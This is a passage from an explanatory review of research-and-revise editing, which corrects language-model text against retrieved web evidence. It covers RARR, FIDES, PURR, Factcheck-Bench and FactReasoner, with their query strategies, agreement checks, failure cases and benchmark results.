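# Research-and-revise editing: correcting finished model text against retrieved evidence

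## What research-and-revise editing is and where it came from

Research-and-revise editing corrects text that a language model has already written. A program searches for evidence on the claims in the text and rewrites the parts that the evidence contradicts. It should leave the rest unchanged. The reader gets the corrected text and a few short passages from web pages that support it.

Text from language models needs this kind of correction because the models write fluently on almost any subject but get some facts wrong or make statements that nobody can find a source for. Researchers call both hallucinations. A magazine editor whose best writer is careless about dates has much the same problem, and usually corrects the article rather than discarding it.

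*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gave the task its standard form. The name, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, refers to both the paper and the system it describes. The input is a passage x, which can come from any text-generating model. The outputs are a revised passage y and an attribution report A, which is a small set of evidence snippets (short passages cut from retrieved pages). In a good revision, the snippets in A support the content of y, and y is still recognisably x. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. An editor could meet the first by replacing x with any retrieved document, which would support itself perfectly, or the second by returning x unchanged.

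### A passage about noses

Gao and colleagues included a few worked examples in their language model's instructions to show it the task. One is a four-sentence passage on the nasal cycle, in which the nose alternates between nostrils. Its second sentence is "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes."

The system starts with research, writing questions about the passage that a person might type into a search engine, such as "Does the nose switch between nostrils?", "How often does it switch?", "Why does it switch?" and "What is the nasal cycle?" It runs a search for each question. The "how often" search finds an article that gives an average of about two hours, citing a small 2016 study in *PLOS One*.

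The system then starts the revision by checking whether the snippet contradicts the passage. Here it does, because the answer to the question is "45 minutes" based on the passage alone but "two hours" based on the article. The editor, the model that does the rewriting, replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours" and leaves every other word alone. If the passage and article had agreed, the editor would not have run. Once the system has worked through all its questions, it picks the snippets that best cover them and delivers those as the attribution report.

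The corrected sentence in this example is still a little more specific than the evidence, because the original sentence was about sleep and the snippet gives an average without mentioning sleep. Most readers would accept that, but it means that deciding whether a source supports a sentence takes judgement, even in an example someone chose for its clarity.

### What counts as support

Researchers usually frame that judgement in terms of entailment. One passage entails another if a person who read the first would normally conclude that the second is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction. "The film came out on April 11, 2014" entails "the film came out in 2014", but not the reverse. Two passages can also contradict each other or have no bearing on each other. An entailment model is a program that estimates which of these relations holds. The correction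 system in *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses one that labels each pair of passages as entailing, contradicting or neutral and attaches a probability to the label.

A retrieved snippet can support half of a sentence and contradict the other half, so many systems split the text into atomic claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define an atomic unit as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence describing Mount Rainier as one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because it lies close to heavily populated areas. The sentence contains two facts, and the evidence for them may be on different pages. Because the original sentence begins with "It", the splitting step also has to restore the mountain's name, or a search on the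 claim will find nothing useful.

Attribution is the degree to which identified sources support the content of a text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a statement s is attributable to source material P by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In one example, the source is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the source doesn't give his age and the listener has to calculate it from the two dates. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested on its own until someone specifies who "he" was and when he was that age.

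Preservation is the degree to which an edited text keeps the content, purpose, structure and style of the original. An editor can preserve a text poorly even when every fact is right, for instance by reordering words or adding unrequested information. Over-editing means changing more than the correction requires.

### A supported statement can be false

None of these terms refers to truth, and this is deliberate. Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgements of factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid calling their own work "fact-checking" because a claim supported by a source can still be wrong if the source is wrong.

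A model's answers can be supported by quotations much more often than they are true. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to answer questions and quote a web page in support. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% supported and plausible. When raters compared the same answers with reference answers, without seeing the quotations, they judged only 22.2% truthful and informative.

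Part of this came from how the raters read their instructions, which had not covered slogans and fiction. Menick and colleagues also point to a problem that is harder to fix, which is that a false answer can have a source to quote when the true one does not. Web pages that debunk the myth about using ten percent of the brain are easy to find, but a search may well find no page stating that an energy drink does not cause wings to grow.

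This is a hazard for an editor that works from retrieved pages, because if it follows its snippets faithfully, it will copy a source's mistake into a sentence that was right. RARR does not guard against this. Gao and colleagues count a statement as attributed if any source supports it, even when other sources contradict it, and they leave the user to decide whether a source deserves trust (the user can also restrict the search to a chosen collection). Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) write in *LaMDA*, the paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, that known sources do not guarantee accuracy, but they let people judge a reply by how reliable its source is and how faithfully the reply reproduces it.

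### Why edit afterwards

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues sort methods for preventing or correcting a model's mistakes by when they intervene: during training, during generation, or once the answer is complete. Training a model to be more accurate requires access to its internals and a lot of computing power, so most people who use a closed commercial model or a very large one cannot do it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* gives the same reason for correcting medical answers claim by claim after the model has produced them. An editor that needs only the finished text can work with any model's output, including a new model's, without retraining.

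The more serious alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches first and the model writes from the results. Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models working this way add information that is not in the retrieved documents or ignore the documents, and sometimes contradict them. Their output therefore still needs checking.

Gao and colleagues also argued in 2022 that language models had become good at producing text with suitable content and presentation, but were still unreliable on particular facts. Editing a finished draft keeps the content and presentation while correcting the facts. The method therefore suits drafts that are sound apart from their details, and they concede that small edits can't fix a passage that rests on a mistaken premise.

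Retrieving sources after writing is still less common than retrieving them before. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence, collected through a literature search in February 2025. Of the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve before the model writes and 18% retrieve after.

### From updating Wikipedia to revising a chatbot

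The editing part of the method is older than the search part. In *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*, Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019) wanted to automate updates to Wikipedia. Their system received an outdated sentence and a short claim containing the new information, so it didn't need to search for evidence. It had to make the sentence agree with the claim while changing as little as possible. One model blanked out the words that conflicted with the claim, until the remaining text neither agreed nor disagreed with it. A second model then used the claim to complete the sentence.

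When this worked, the system corrected only the error. Given a claim that the sequel to the film *Rio* came out in 2014, it changed 2012 to 2014 and left the rest alone. Its failures came from over-editing. Given a claim that the producer Albert S. Ruddy was born in 1930 rather than 1940, it corrected the year but also changed his birth month from March to December and his birthplace from Canada to China. The blanking step had removed too much, and the second model invented details to fill the gaps.

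Too little editing did no better. One comparison system kept more of the original wording than Shah and colleagues' system, but crowdworkers rated its agreement with the claim 2.75 out of 5, against 4.00 for theirs. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) later set the same task in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, using real Wikipedia revisions. The task is to make the smallest change that brings an outdated sentence into line with a new claim.

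Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, added the search for evidence. Their system took a short claim written by a person, which might be true or false, retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and rewrote the claim so that the passages supported it. Large collections of corrected claims did not exist, so they trained the editor by hiding words in claims and having it restore them from evidence. They also required a correction to address the error in the claim, because evidence can support a rewrite that changes the subject. For example, "France is in South America" could become "France is a republic", which is true, but the correction a reader wants is "France is in Europe".

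Corrections were less accurate with retrieved evidence. A version of their system that did learn from ready-made corrections produced satisfactory ones for 68.9% of claims with hand-picked evidence and 48.9% with evidence from a search. The claims were single sentences with errors that annotators had introduced on purpose. A paragraph from a language model has several sentences that depend on each other, and its errors come from the model itself.

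LaMDA applied the loop to a language model's own drafts. The base model first wrote a reply that the user didn't see. In a second phase, which Thoppilan and colleagues called Research, LaMDA sent queries to a set of tools that included a search system, read the results, and either sent another query or wrote the final reply. If the draft gave Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search system returned 35, the final reply gave his age as 35. LaMDA learned to do this from crowdworkers, who looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote them with sources.

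Another of their examples shows that the loop was not designed to preserve the parts of a draft that need no correction. A user asked what LaMDA thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praised them, expressed a preference for the later work, and added that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. That is hardly possible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Two queries found nothing to support the claim, and the final reply dropped it. But the reply also dropped the preference for the later work and instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. Such changes do no harm in conversation, where many replies would have served, but they matter when somebody wants to correct a paragraph and keep the rest of it.

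### What RARR added

Gao and colleagues applied this loop, previously part of a chatbot, to text from any source. They tested it on factual answers, chains of reasoning and dialogue replies from three language models of the time (PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA). Earlier editing models were trained on Wikipedia sentences or crowdworkers' rewrites. RARR instead used PaLM, a Google model now several generations old, and learned each step from a handful of worked examples like the one about the nose. It found evidence through ordinary web search.

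Gao and colleagues also changed how editors are scored. Shah and colleagues, and Thorne and Vlachos in their automatic tests, had compared the system's output with a reference correction, which exists only for a few specialised kinds of text. Gao and colleagues instead measured how well the snippets supported the passage before and after editing. They also measured preservation by asking people whether the revision kept the original's intent and by counting how many characters had changed, so an editor could no longer score well by rewriting everything to match its sources.

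Although the method can edit text from any model, it did not improve attribution for every kind of text. On summaries of news stories, the automatic estimate of attribution fell slightly after editing, partly because a search for a little-known person tends to return someone else with the same name. On informal explanations full of opinion, the estimate hardly changed.

The research-and-revise outline has stayed in use longer than the models it was first built on. Yan and colleagues replaced RARR's questions with atomic claims but kept its revision stage, which in their example corrects the location of Mount Rainier from Oregon to Washington. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues weigh the evidence for all the claims in an answer together, and repeat the checking and rewriting until the answer reaches a set level of support or stops improving.

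## Finding evidence for the claims in a finished text

A research-and-revise system starts with a finished passage and a search engine. It has to work out what to search for, then pick a few useful sentences from the pages that come back. If it picks the wrong ones, the editor will miss an error or introduce a new one.

RARR generates its search questions with PaLM, prompted with six worked examples. A single attempt can overlook part of the passage, so Gao and colleagues run this step three times and pool the questions. RARR sends each question to Google Search and retrieves five web pages. It slides a four-sentence window down each page, breaking at headings, and treats each window as a candidate snippet. A smaller model scores each candidate's relevance to the question, and RARR keeps the highest-scoring one.

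The score depends only on the question and the snippet, so a snippet can rank first whether or not it agrees with the passage. Gao and colleagues describe no minimum score, so RARR keeps a snippet for every question, even if none of the five pages contains the answer.

### What to type into the search box

Searching with the whole passage, or with each sentence separately, is simpler than generating questions, and Gao and colleagues tried both. The table gives their automatic estimate of attribution before and after editing, with F1AP, the score that combines attribution and preservation, in brackets.

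| Search query | Factual answers | Reasoning chains | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 45.6 → 54.9 (68.1) | 37.6 → 45.1 (60.0) | 18.8 → 29.4 (43.1) |
| Each sentence | 49.1 → 52.1 (67.8) | 43.7 → 44.3 (61.2) | 19.0 → 19.6 (32.6) |
| Whole passage | 45.4 → 47.2 (63.8) | 39.4 → 30.3 (46.4) | 19.7 → 20.6 (34.0) |

Searching with the whole passage worked badly, even though Gao and colleagues kept three snippets per search to make the comparison fairer. It found pages about the general topic that rarely addressed the doubtful details. On reasoning chains, editing from those pages made attribution nine points worse.

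Sentence queries raised attribution by only 3.0, 0.6 and 0.6 points on the three kinds of text, against 9.3, 7.5 and 10.6 with generated questions. Their combined scores for factual answers and reasoning chains were still almost as good, because the text changed very little, with preservation at 97% or higher on all three kinds. Gao and colleagues scored each method against the snippets it had found, so the starting figures also differ, although the passages were the same. Before any editing, factual answers and reasoning chains already agreed better with the snippets from sentence queries, as one would expect if searching for a sentence tends to turn up pages containing something like it.

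Sentence queries and questions performed similarly partly because the search results included Wikipedia. PaLM's factual answers often read like encyclopedia entries, so a sentence from one makes a good query for finding the real entry. When Gao and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the results, F1AP on factual answers fell from 67.8 to 60.3 with sentence queries, but only from 68.1 to 64.3 with questions. On reasoning chains, sentence queries lost their small lead over questions.

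Searching with a claim can also find pages that contain the same mistake. One passage contained the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." A search for that sentence found an article that also named California. RARR instead searched with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", which doesn't suggest an answer, and found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. The editor then had to change the passage, which lowered its preservation score, so RARR's search resulted in a lower F1AP even though it was more impartial.

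Gao and colleagues use the case to warn that using a sentence as the search query encourages confirmation bias, and that attributing a claim to a source does not show that the claim is correct. The second point may apply to their own example, since California has long grown far more peaches than any other state. A neutral question makes it easier to find evidence against a claim, but that evidence can also be wrong.

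### One search per fact

Questions can also leave claims unchecked. Yan and colleagues show a question-based system that generates three questions for the passage about Mount Rainier. One is about the mountain's height, which has nothing to do with the passage. None is about why the volcano is so dangerous, so the system never searches for evidence on the claim about nearby populated areas.

FIDES uses the claims themselves as search queries. A language model first divides the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. It then splits each sentence into atomic claims, four in the Mount Rainier example, and sends each one to Bing. The rest of the search closely follows RARR: it retrieves five pages per query, divides them into four-sentence chunks and keeps one snippet. FIDES then groups the snippets by original sentence, so two sources can together support one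 sentence.

Yan and colleagues compared FIDES with their own reproduction of RARR, because they could not get the original test passages. They drew 150 questions from each of six datasets and used GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which were already ageing by 2025. Their main score combines attribution with a measure of how much of the retrieved text is useful. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, FIDES scored 0.714 with GPT-3.5 and the reproduced RARR scored 0.534.

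Most of FIDES's lead over RARR existed before either system edited the answers. The unedited answers had an attribution score of 0.665 against FIDES's snippets and 0.508 against RARR's. Editing raised the score by 0.016 for FIDES and 0.048 for RARR. FIDES was better at finding support for what the model had already written, but there is little evidence here that it was better at correcting the text.

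FIDES's lead in attribution did not extend to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. After editing, RARR with Gemini reached an attribution of 0.656 and FIDES reached 0.587. FIDES still had the higher combined score because less of what it retrieved was irrelevant.

In a cleaner test, Yan and colleagues changed only the queries inside FIDES. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, attribution after editing was 0.681 with atomic claims, 0.597 with whole sentences and 0.564 with generated questions. Atomic claims scored highest on all five datasets in this test, while second place varied between sentences and questions. Removing the instruction to replace pronouns lowered attribution on Natural Questions only slightly, from 0.681 to 0.666.

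These numbers have the same weakness as the sentence queries in RARR. An atomic claim is a statement, and searching for a statement favours pages that make it. When FIDES searched for evidence that Tom Brady has the most Super Bowl rings of any player, it found a page that stated this in nearly the same words, whereas RARR's snippet required some inference. Such a close match is useful when the claim is true, but if the claim is a popular mistake, a page repeating it counts as support and raises the attribution score. The test of different queries cannot separate this effect from better coverage.

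### Where the failures come from

*PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) describes a small editor trained to repair deliberately corrupted text, with the same kind of research stage as RARR. To find out which part of the process caused failures, Chen and colleagues took 20 factual answers whose attribution was still below 0.30 after editing and assigned each a cause. In 35% of them, the questions had not covered everything in the passage, and in another 45% the search had missed the best evidence. The editor caused one failure (5%). The remaining 15% had miscellaneous causes, such as passages that made no sense without their context.

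In one case, the draft said that Bryce Dallas Howard played Cindy Lou Who's mother in the 2018 film *The Grinch*. The search missed a page naming the real actor, Rashida Jones, and the editor left the error in place.

Incomplete questions can also lead the editor to introduce errors. A passage about the television series *Legends of Tomorrow* dated the finale of its third season to April 9, 2018. The questions didn't cover the whole passage, and the editor changed the date to October 10, 2017, when the season began. It also changed the title and running time, and the attribution score stayed at 0.01.

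Chen and colleagues considered search much harder to fix than question generation. However, their sample was small, and it was biased because they chose cases with low attribution. This excluded cases where the editor rewrote a passage needlessly but matched its sources. PURR also generated its questions with a small model. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 passages, RARR's questions, written by the much larger PaLM, covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of them.

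Even a good question won't find evidence if nobody has written the answer down. Gao and colleagues found that their search did best on distinct things such as a film, a major event or a person, and worst on generic objects and abstract claims. Their example is "Video games require electricity." Few people write this down because almost everyone knows it, and the pages that contain the words are about something else. For little-known people, the search can return a namesake, which is the same problem that hurt RARR on news summaries.

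A retrieval system can miss evidence that exists because the claim is worded differently. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran the same retrieval systems on several collections of claims. One system, SANCTUARY, found 65% of the relevant documents in its top five results when experts had written the claims and the evidence was in biomedical abstracts. It found 12% when the claims were social-media posts about climate and the evidence was again in scientific abstracts. Some of the difference is due to the climate collection being far larger (394,000 abstracts against 5,000), but people posting about climate also don't use the vocabulary of climate science.

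When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence chosen by human annotators, the models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. They also found that poor evidence can be worse than none. On the climate posts, language models judged claims less accurately with search results than with the claim alone.

### What more searching buys

RARR and FIDES search once for each question or claim and use whatever results they get. A person checking a fact would read the first results and, if those didn't help, search again with different words. Since 2024, researchers have built agents that work this way, in which a language model chooses the next step after each search.

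The first benefit was lower cost. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses an agent that either gives a verdict on a claim or writes another search query, depending on its confidence. It did slightly better than systems that retrieve a fixed amount of evidence for every claim, and cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average, largely by skipping searches for information the model already had.

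Searching separately for each claim also repeats work, because neighbouring claims are often about the same person or event. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that earlier checking systems that handled each claim separately made between 36 and 104 searches per text, and between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links they retrieved were repeats. Their EAVer system groups claims about the same subject, searches only if the model is unsure of one of them, and keeps a short note of its findings to use on later claims. It made about three searches per text and was more accurate than the best competing search system on both of the paper's benchmarks.

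Skipping searches is risky for an editor, because language models tend to accept false claims that sound plausible. On one of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 working without search marked 69% of the unsupported claims as supported. The rate was 42% for EAVer and 38% for VeriFastScore, an older system that searches for every sentence.

Those agents save money by searching less. Results from 2026 on whether searching more finds more errors are mostly discouraging. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, found that accuracy in question answering rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. On HotpotQA, combining keyword search with search by meaning and then re-ranking the results also helped, adding 9.3 points on average.

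In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied a situation close to editing by putting a model's own earlier wrong answer into the conversation and letting the model search a fixed collection of documents. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 points, but raised accuracy by only about 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. When they placed the right page at the top of the first results, the agents often didn't open it. They also gave the models the decisive passage directly, which raised accuracy by 51 points for one model and 22 for the other compared with an uninformative passage, on about 25 questions each. An agent that chooses which pages to open can miss one that RARR would have processed, since RARR cuts up all five pages it retrieves.

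In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of repeated searching on individual claims. They checked 293 claims with one fairly small model (9 billion parameters), first against small collections containing little besides the relevant passages, then against all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages. They compared a single search with several procedures that could search again, including an agent that chose its own searches.

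In the small stores, one search found all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so further searching could add almost nothing. In the full collections, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the repeated-search procedures recovered the loss. On the Wikipedia claims, the agent made roughly eight or nine model calls per claim but finished with complete evidence for only 85 of 128 claims, compared with 109 for the single search, partly because it left some passages it had found out of its final selection. The agent was more accurate than the single search on two sets of claims and less accurate on the third, but rerunning the single search changed the scores by similar amounts. A larger model might use the extra searches better. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but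 not on claims drawn from Wikipedia.

Their figures suggest that search is only sometimes the weak point. It clearly was for the real-world claims, where a single search found every page the annotators cited for only 6 of 99 claims. On the Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the system was right on 101 of 128 whether it searched the small stores or the full one. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from 65 claims that the annotators had marked as impossible to settle from Wikipedia. When little or nothing on the subject was available, the model correctly declined to judge most of them. Once the search could return pages on the right subject, it declared 48 of the 65 supported or refuted. An editor that made the same mistake would rewrite a sentence because it had found a page on the right topic, even though the page did not contradict the sentence.

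## Deciding whether the evidence calls for a change

RARR runs an agreement check before every edit, so a relevant snippet alone does not trigger a change. The check takes one question, the snippet retrieved for it, and the passage with any earlier edits applied. PaLM first generates the answers that the passage and the snippet each imply, then outputs whether they agree. In the example about the nose, it compared 45 minutes with two hours.

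The question keeps the comparison narrow. An article on the nasal cycle will differ from a four-sentence passage in many ways that don't matter, but the check covers only how often the nostrils switch.

Gao and colleagues tested the check by removing it, so that the editor revised the passage in response to every snippet. On PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, preservation fell from 89.6 to 82.6. Attribution also fell, from 54.9 to 50.6, even though the editor was now working every snippet into the text. Both drops are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of the full system. On dialogue replies, preservation fell by eight points and attribution hardly changed. Attribution ended up slightly higher without the check only on reasoning chains, where the loss of preservation cancelled out the gain.

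One passage claimed that ocean currents had introduced the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet, from a website on invasive species, listed ballast water, which ships carry for stability, as a major route by which foreign marine species spread. It gave no information about how this starfish had arrived. Without the check, the editor replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water", which conflicted with the passage's own description of the starfish as native to the reef.

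With the check in place, RARR mostly leaves sound passages alone. It made no edit to 90% of the Natural Questions answers that human raters had judged almost fully supported before editing, and its edits to the other 10% were not necessarily harmful. Chen and colleagues are stricter, counting an edit as unnecessary only if the attribution score started above 0.9 and the edit lowered it by more than 0.1. By that definition, PURR made no unnecessary edits to the 150 test passages, but the definition does not count needless rewrites that leave the score unchanged. PURR has no separate agreement check, but its editor reads all the snippets at once and can return the text unchanged.

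### When the search settles nothing

RARR's check has two outcomes, agreement and disagreement, but the evidence may neither support nor contradict a claim. An editor should keep a supported claim and correct a contradicted one. What it should do when the search finds nothing useful is much less obvious.

RARR usually keeps such claims. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is only sometimes right, because some need no source while others are hallucinations that the editor should remove.

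In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), ten annotators, all familiar with fact-checking, examined 661 factual claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. Five automatically retrieved snippets per claim were enough to settle 439 of them. The annotators searched by hand for evidence on the remaining 222 and found that 125 were true and 76 were false. They could not settle the other 21.

Deleting all 222 claims would have removed more true statements than false ones, while keeping them all would have left at least 76 errors. The proportions would be different for ordinary text, because Wang and colleagues deliberately collected answers that were likely to contain mistakes. But editors would still face the same problem, because a failed search is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Many of the true claims that needed a manual search concerned specialist knowledge or facts little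 known outside a particular country or company. The claims that nobody could settle included some about genetics, black holes, and private matters such as a company's revenue.

It can also be hard to recognise when the evidence does not settle a claim. Wang and colleagues labelled each snippet as supporting, partially supporting, refuting or irrelevant. For the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, a partially supporting snippet might confirm only that he is the CEO. A refuting snippet had to contain a fact that clearly contradicted the claim. Even so, they sometimes found it hard to tell refuting snippets from irrelevant ones. About two-thirds of the snippets were irrelevant.

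The language models of the time were poor at this task. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, chose the right label for 36.5% of the snippets. Merging full and partial support raised its accuracy to 56.7%, slightly below the 60.7% of a much smaller entailment model. Refutation, the label that should trigger an edit, was the one that ChatGPT handled worst, with an F1 score of about 0.1 out of 1. (F1 is low if a model misses many cases or raises many false alarms.)

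Systems did better when they judged a whole claim from several snippets. The best one that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4 with Google Search, caught 80% of the false claims. But only 52% of the claims it marked as false were false, so an editor acting on its verdicts would have rewritten almost as many correct claims as incorrect ones. These results are from 2023, and current models are far stronger, although the small model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested in 2026 also gave firm verdicts too readily.

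### Different answers that are both true

RARR treats different answers to the same question as a disagreement, but both can be right. One passage correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR retrieved a page promoting the series on the website of MeTV, a channel that shows old programmes. The channels differed, so the editor changed NBC to MeTV but kept the dates. The revised sentence wrongly stated that the original run was on MeTV, which only showed repeats.

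The system needed to detect that the passage and the page were about different broadcasts. Checking the quality of the source would not have helped, because the page was accurate and MeTV is a reliable source on its own broadcasts. The system did make this kind of distinction in a passage that dated "God Save the Queen" as the British national anthem to 1745, the year it was first performed. The snippet described it as a national anthem in 1825, and the editor corrected the date.

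An editing model can also make a wrong change when the evidence mentions a relevant name close to the answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the draft stated that the first captive orca, Wanda, was put in the Seattle Aquarium in 1965. One retrieved snippet described a crew from Marineland of the Pacific trying to catch her in 1961, and another confirmed the year and her name. PURR changed the date to 1961 and the aquarium to Marineland. Chen and colleagues attribute this error to distracting evidence, because the snippets mention Marineland only as the crew's employer.

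By most accounts the crew did take Wanda to Marineland, where she soon died, so the revised sentence is probably true. But it is a poor edit for a system meant to provide attribution, because a reader who checked the quoted snippets would not find where she was kept. Its automatic scores still meet Chen and colleagues' definition of a good edit, with attribution rising from 0.33 to 0.77 and preservation at 0.77.

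### Sources that contradict each other

Honest sources can disagree, and people can plant false pages for a system to find, as some tests of research reports do. RARR compares the passage with one snippet at a time, so if two snippets disagree, the passage ends up matching whichever one RARR processes last. Gao and colleagues suggest that some applications would need a stricter standard, under which a claim must have a supporting source and no contradicting ones.

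Wang and colleagues gave their annotators rules for these cases. The annotators first set aside irrelevant snippets. They left a claim alone if the remaining evidence fully supported it, and edited it if the evidence refuted it. When some snippets supported the claim and others refuted it, they considered the reliability and number of sources on each side, and edited the claim only if the evidence against it was stronger. When one snippet supported part of a claim and another refuted a different part, the snippets didn't really conflict, so the annotators edited only the refuted part.

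The rules leave a lot to judgement. They give no formula for weighing one good source against three weak ones, and counting sources can mislead when several pages have copied the same mistake. Wang and colleagues say that how to combine conflicting evidence is an open question. Their annotators could search for more information when they were stuck.

Their own example of mixed evidence shows another gap, which is that an edit can go ahead without a check on the source's reliability. The claim is that land exists on Earth, Jupiter and Mars but not on Neptune or the Sun. A Wikipedia article on land partially supports it, and a Reddit post from a forum about the video game *Destiny* contradicts it by asserting that Neptune technically has a surface. Because the two snippets concern different planets, the rule for separate parts applies and calls for an edit, whether or not a gaming forum is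 a good source on Neptune. Neither snippet addresses the claim's clearest mistake, that Jupiter, a gas giant, has land.

### Calculating how likely a claim is to be true

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) replaces this kind of judgement with a calculation. It builds a graph in which every atomic claim and every retrieved source is a node that can be true or false. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, because the system assumes nothing about the text it is checking. Each source starts at 0.99, or lower if there is reason to distrust it.

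A language model then compares each source with each claim. If it finds that the source entails or contradicts the claim, the system links the two nodes and records the model's confidence, p. Each link assigns a weight to every combination of true and false for the source and claim, with a low weight for the combination that would be surprising. For an entailment, the weight is 1 − p if the source is true and the claim is false, and p otherwise. For a contradiction, the weight is 1 − p if both are true, and p otherwise.

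Suppose one source entails a claim with p = 0.8 and another contradicts it with p = 0.9. The table shows the total weight for the claim being true and the total weight for it being false. Each source's entry is a sum over two possibilities, that the source is true (0.99) and that it is false (0.01).

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of the claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
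| Supporting source | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.800 | 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 |
| Contradicting source | 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.900 |
| Product | 0.0432 | 0.0927 |

The probability that the claim is true is 0.0432 divided by the sum of the two products, or 0.32. The claim is more likely false than true because the model assigned the contradiction a higher confidence.

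The same arithmetic can account for a source's reliability. If the contradicting source had started at 0.5 instead of 0.99, its entries would be 0.5 and 0.9, and the claim's probability would rise to 0.68. Other sources can also weaken the contradicting source. When Marinescu and colleagues added a third source that contradicted it but had no bearing on the claim, the claim's probability rose from 0.32 to 0.59.

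A claim with no links in the graph keeps a probability of 0.5, which represents an inconclusive search. FactReasoner counts a claim as supported if its probability is above 0.5. The correction system by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acts on these verdicts, and it treats a claim at exactly 0.5 as unverified and flags it for removal. A claim at 0.32 counts as false, just like one at 0.01, although an editor has much less reason to rewrite the claim at 0.32.

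### What the graph adds

Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions of FactReasoner on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, whose claims people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. The simplest version compares each claim only with the pages retrieved for it. A fuller version compares every claim with every page retrieved for the whole biography. The most complete version also compares the pages with each other, so it can detect when one source contradicts another.

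With Wikipedia as the source and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model making the comparisons, the two larger versions of FactReasoner reached an F1 score of 0.83. Three existing systems that ask a language model for a verdict on each claim scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The simplest version of FactReasoner scored 0.71, slightly below the best of them. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting a page retrieved for one claim count as evidence on another, which the competing systems did not do. Most of the pages agreed, so comparing them with each other added nothing here, and the biographies were a poor test of how well the graph resolves conflicts.

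The lead also nearly disappeared when Google Search supplied the evidence. The larger versions still scored 0.83, but the competing systems reached 0.81 or 0.82.

The calculation depends on accurate comparisons. When Marinescu and colleagues replaced Llama with a small entailment model, the score of the two larger versions fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Those versions then labeled about 16 claims per biography as contradicted, up from two, although the human annotators had marked only about 11 as unsupported. An editor relying on those verdicts would have tried to rewrite half the text. The simplest version, which made fewer comparisons with the same small model, reported only five contradictions. More comparisons give a weak model more chances to report a false contradiction.

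They also need more model calls. For n claims, a system that asks for one verdict per claim needs about n calls. With k pages per claim, the simplest FactReasoner needs up to k × n. If the search returns m different pages in total, comparing every claim with every page takes n × m calls, and comparing the pages with each other adds roughly m² more. The biographies averaged 31 claims, and the Wikipedia search returned up to three pages for each claim. If there were 20 different pages in total, the four methods would need about 31, 93, 620 and 1,020 calls. The version needing 1,020 calls did no better in this test than the one needing 620.

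### Combining sources and judges

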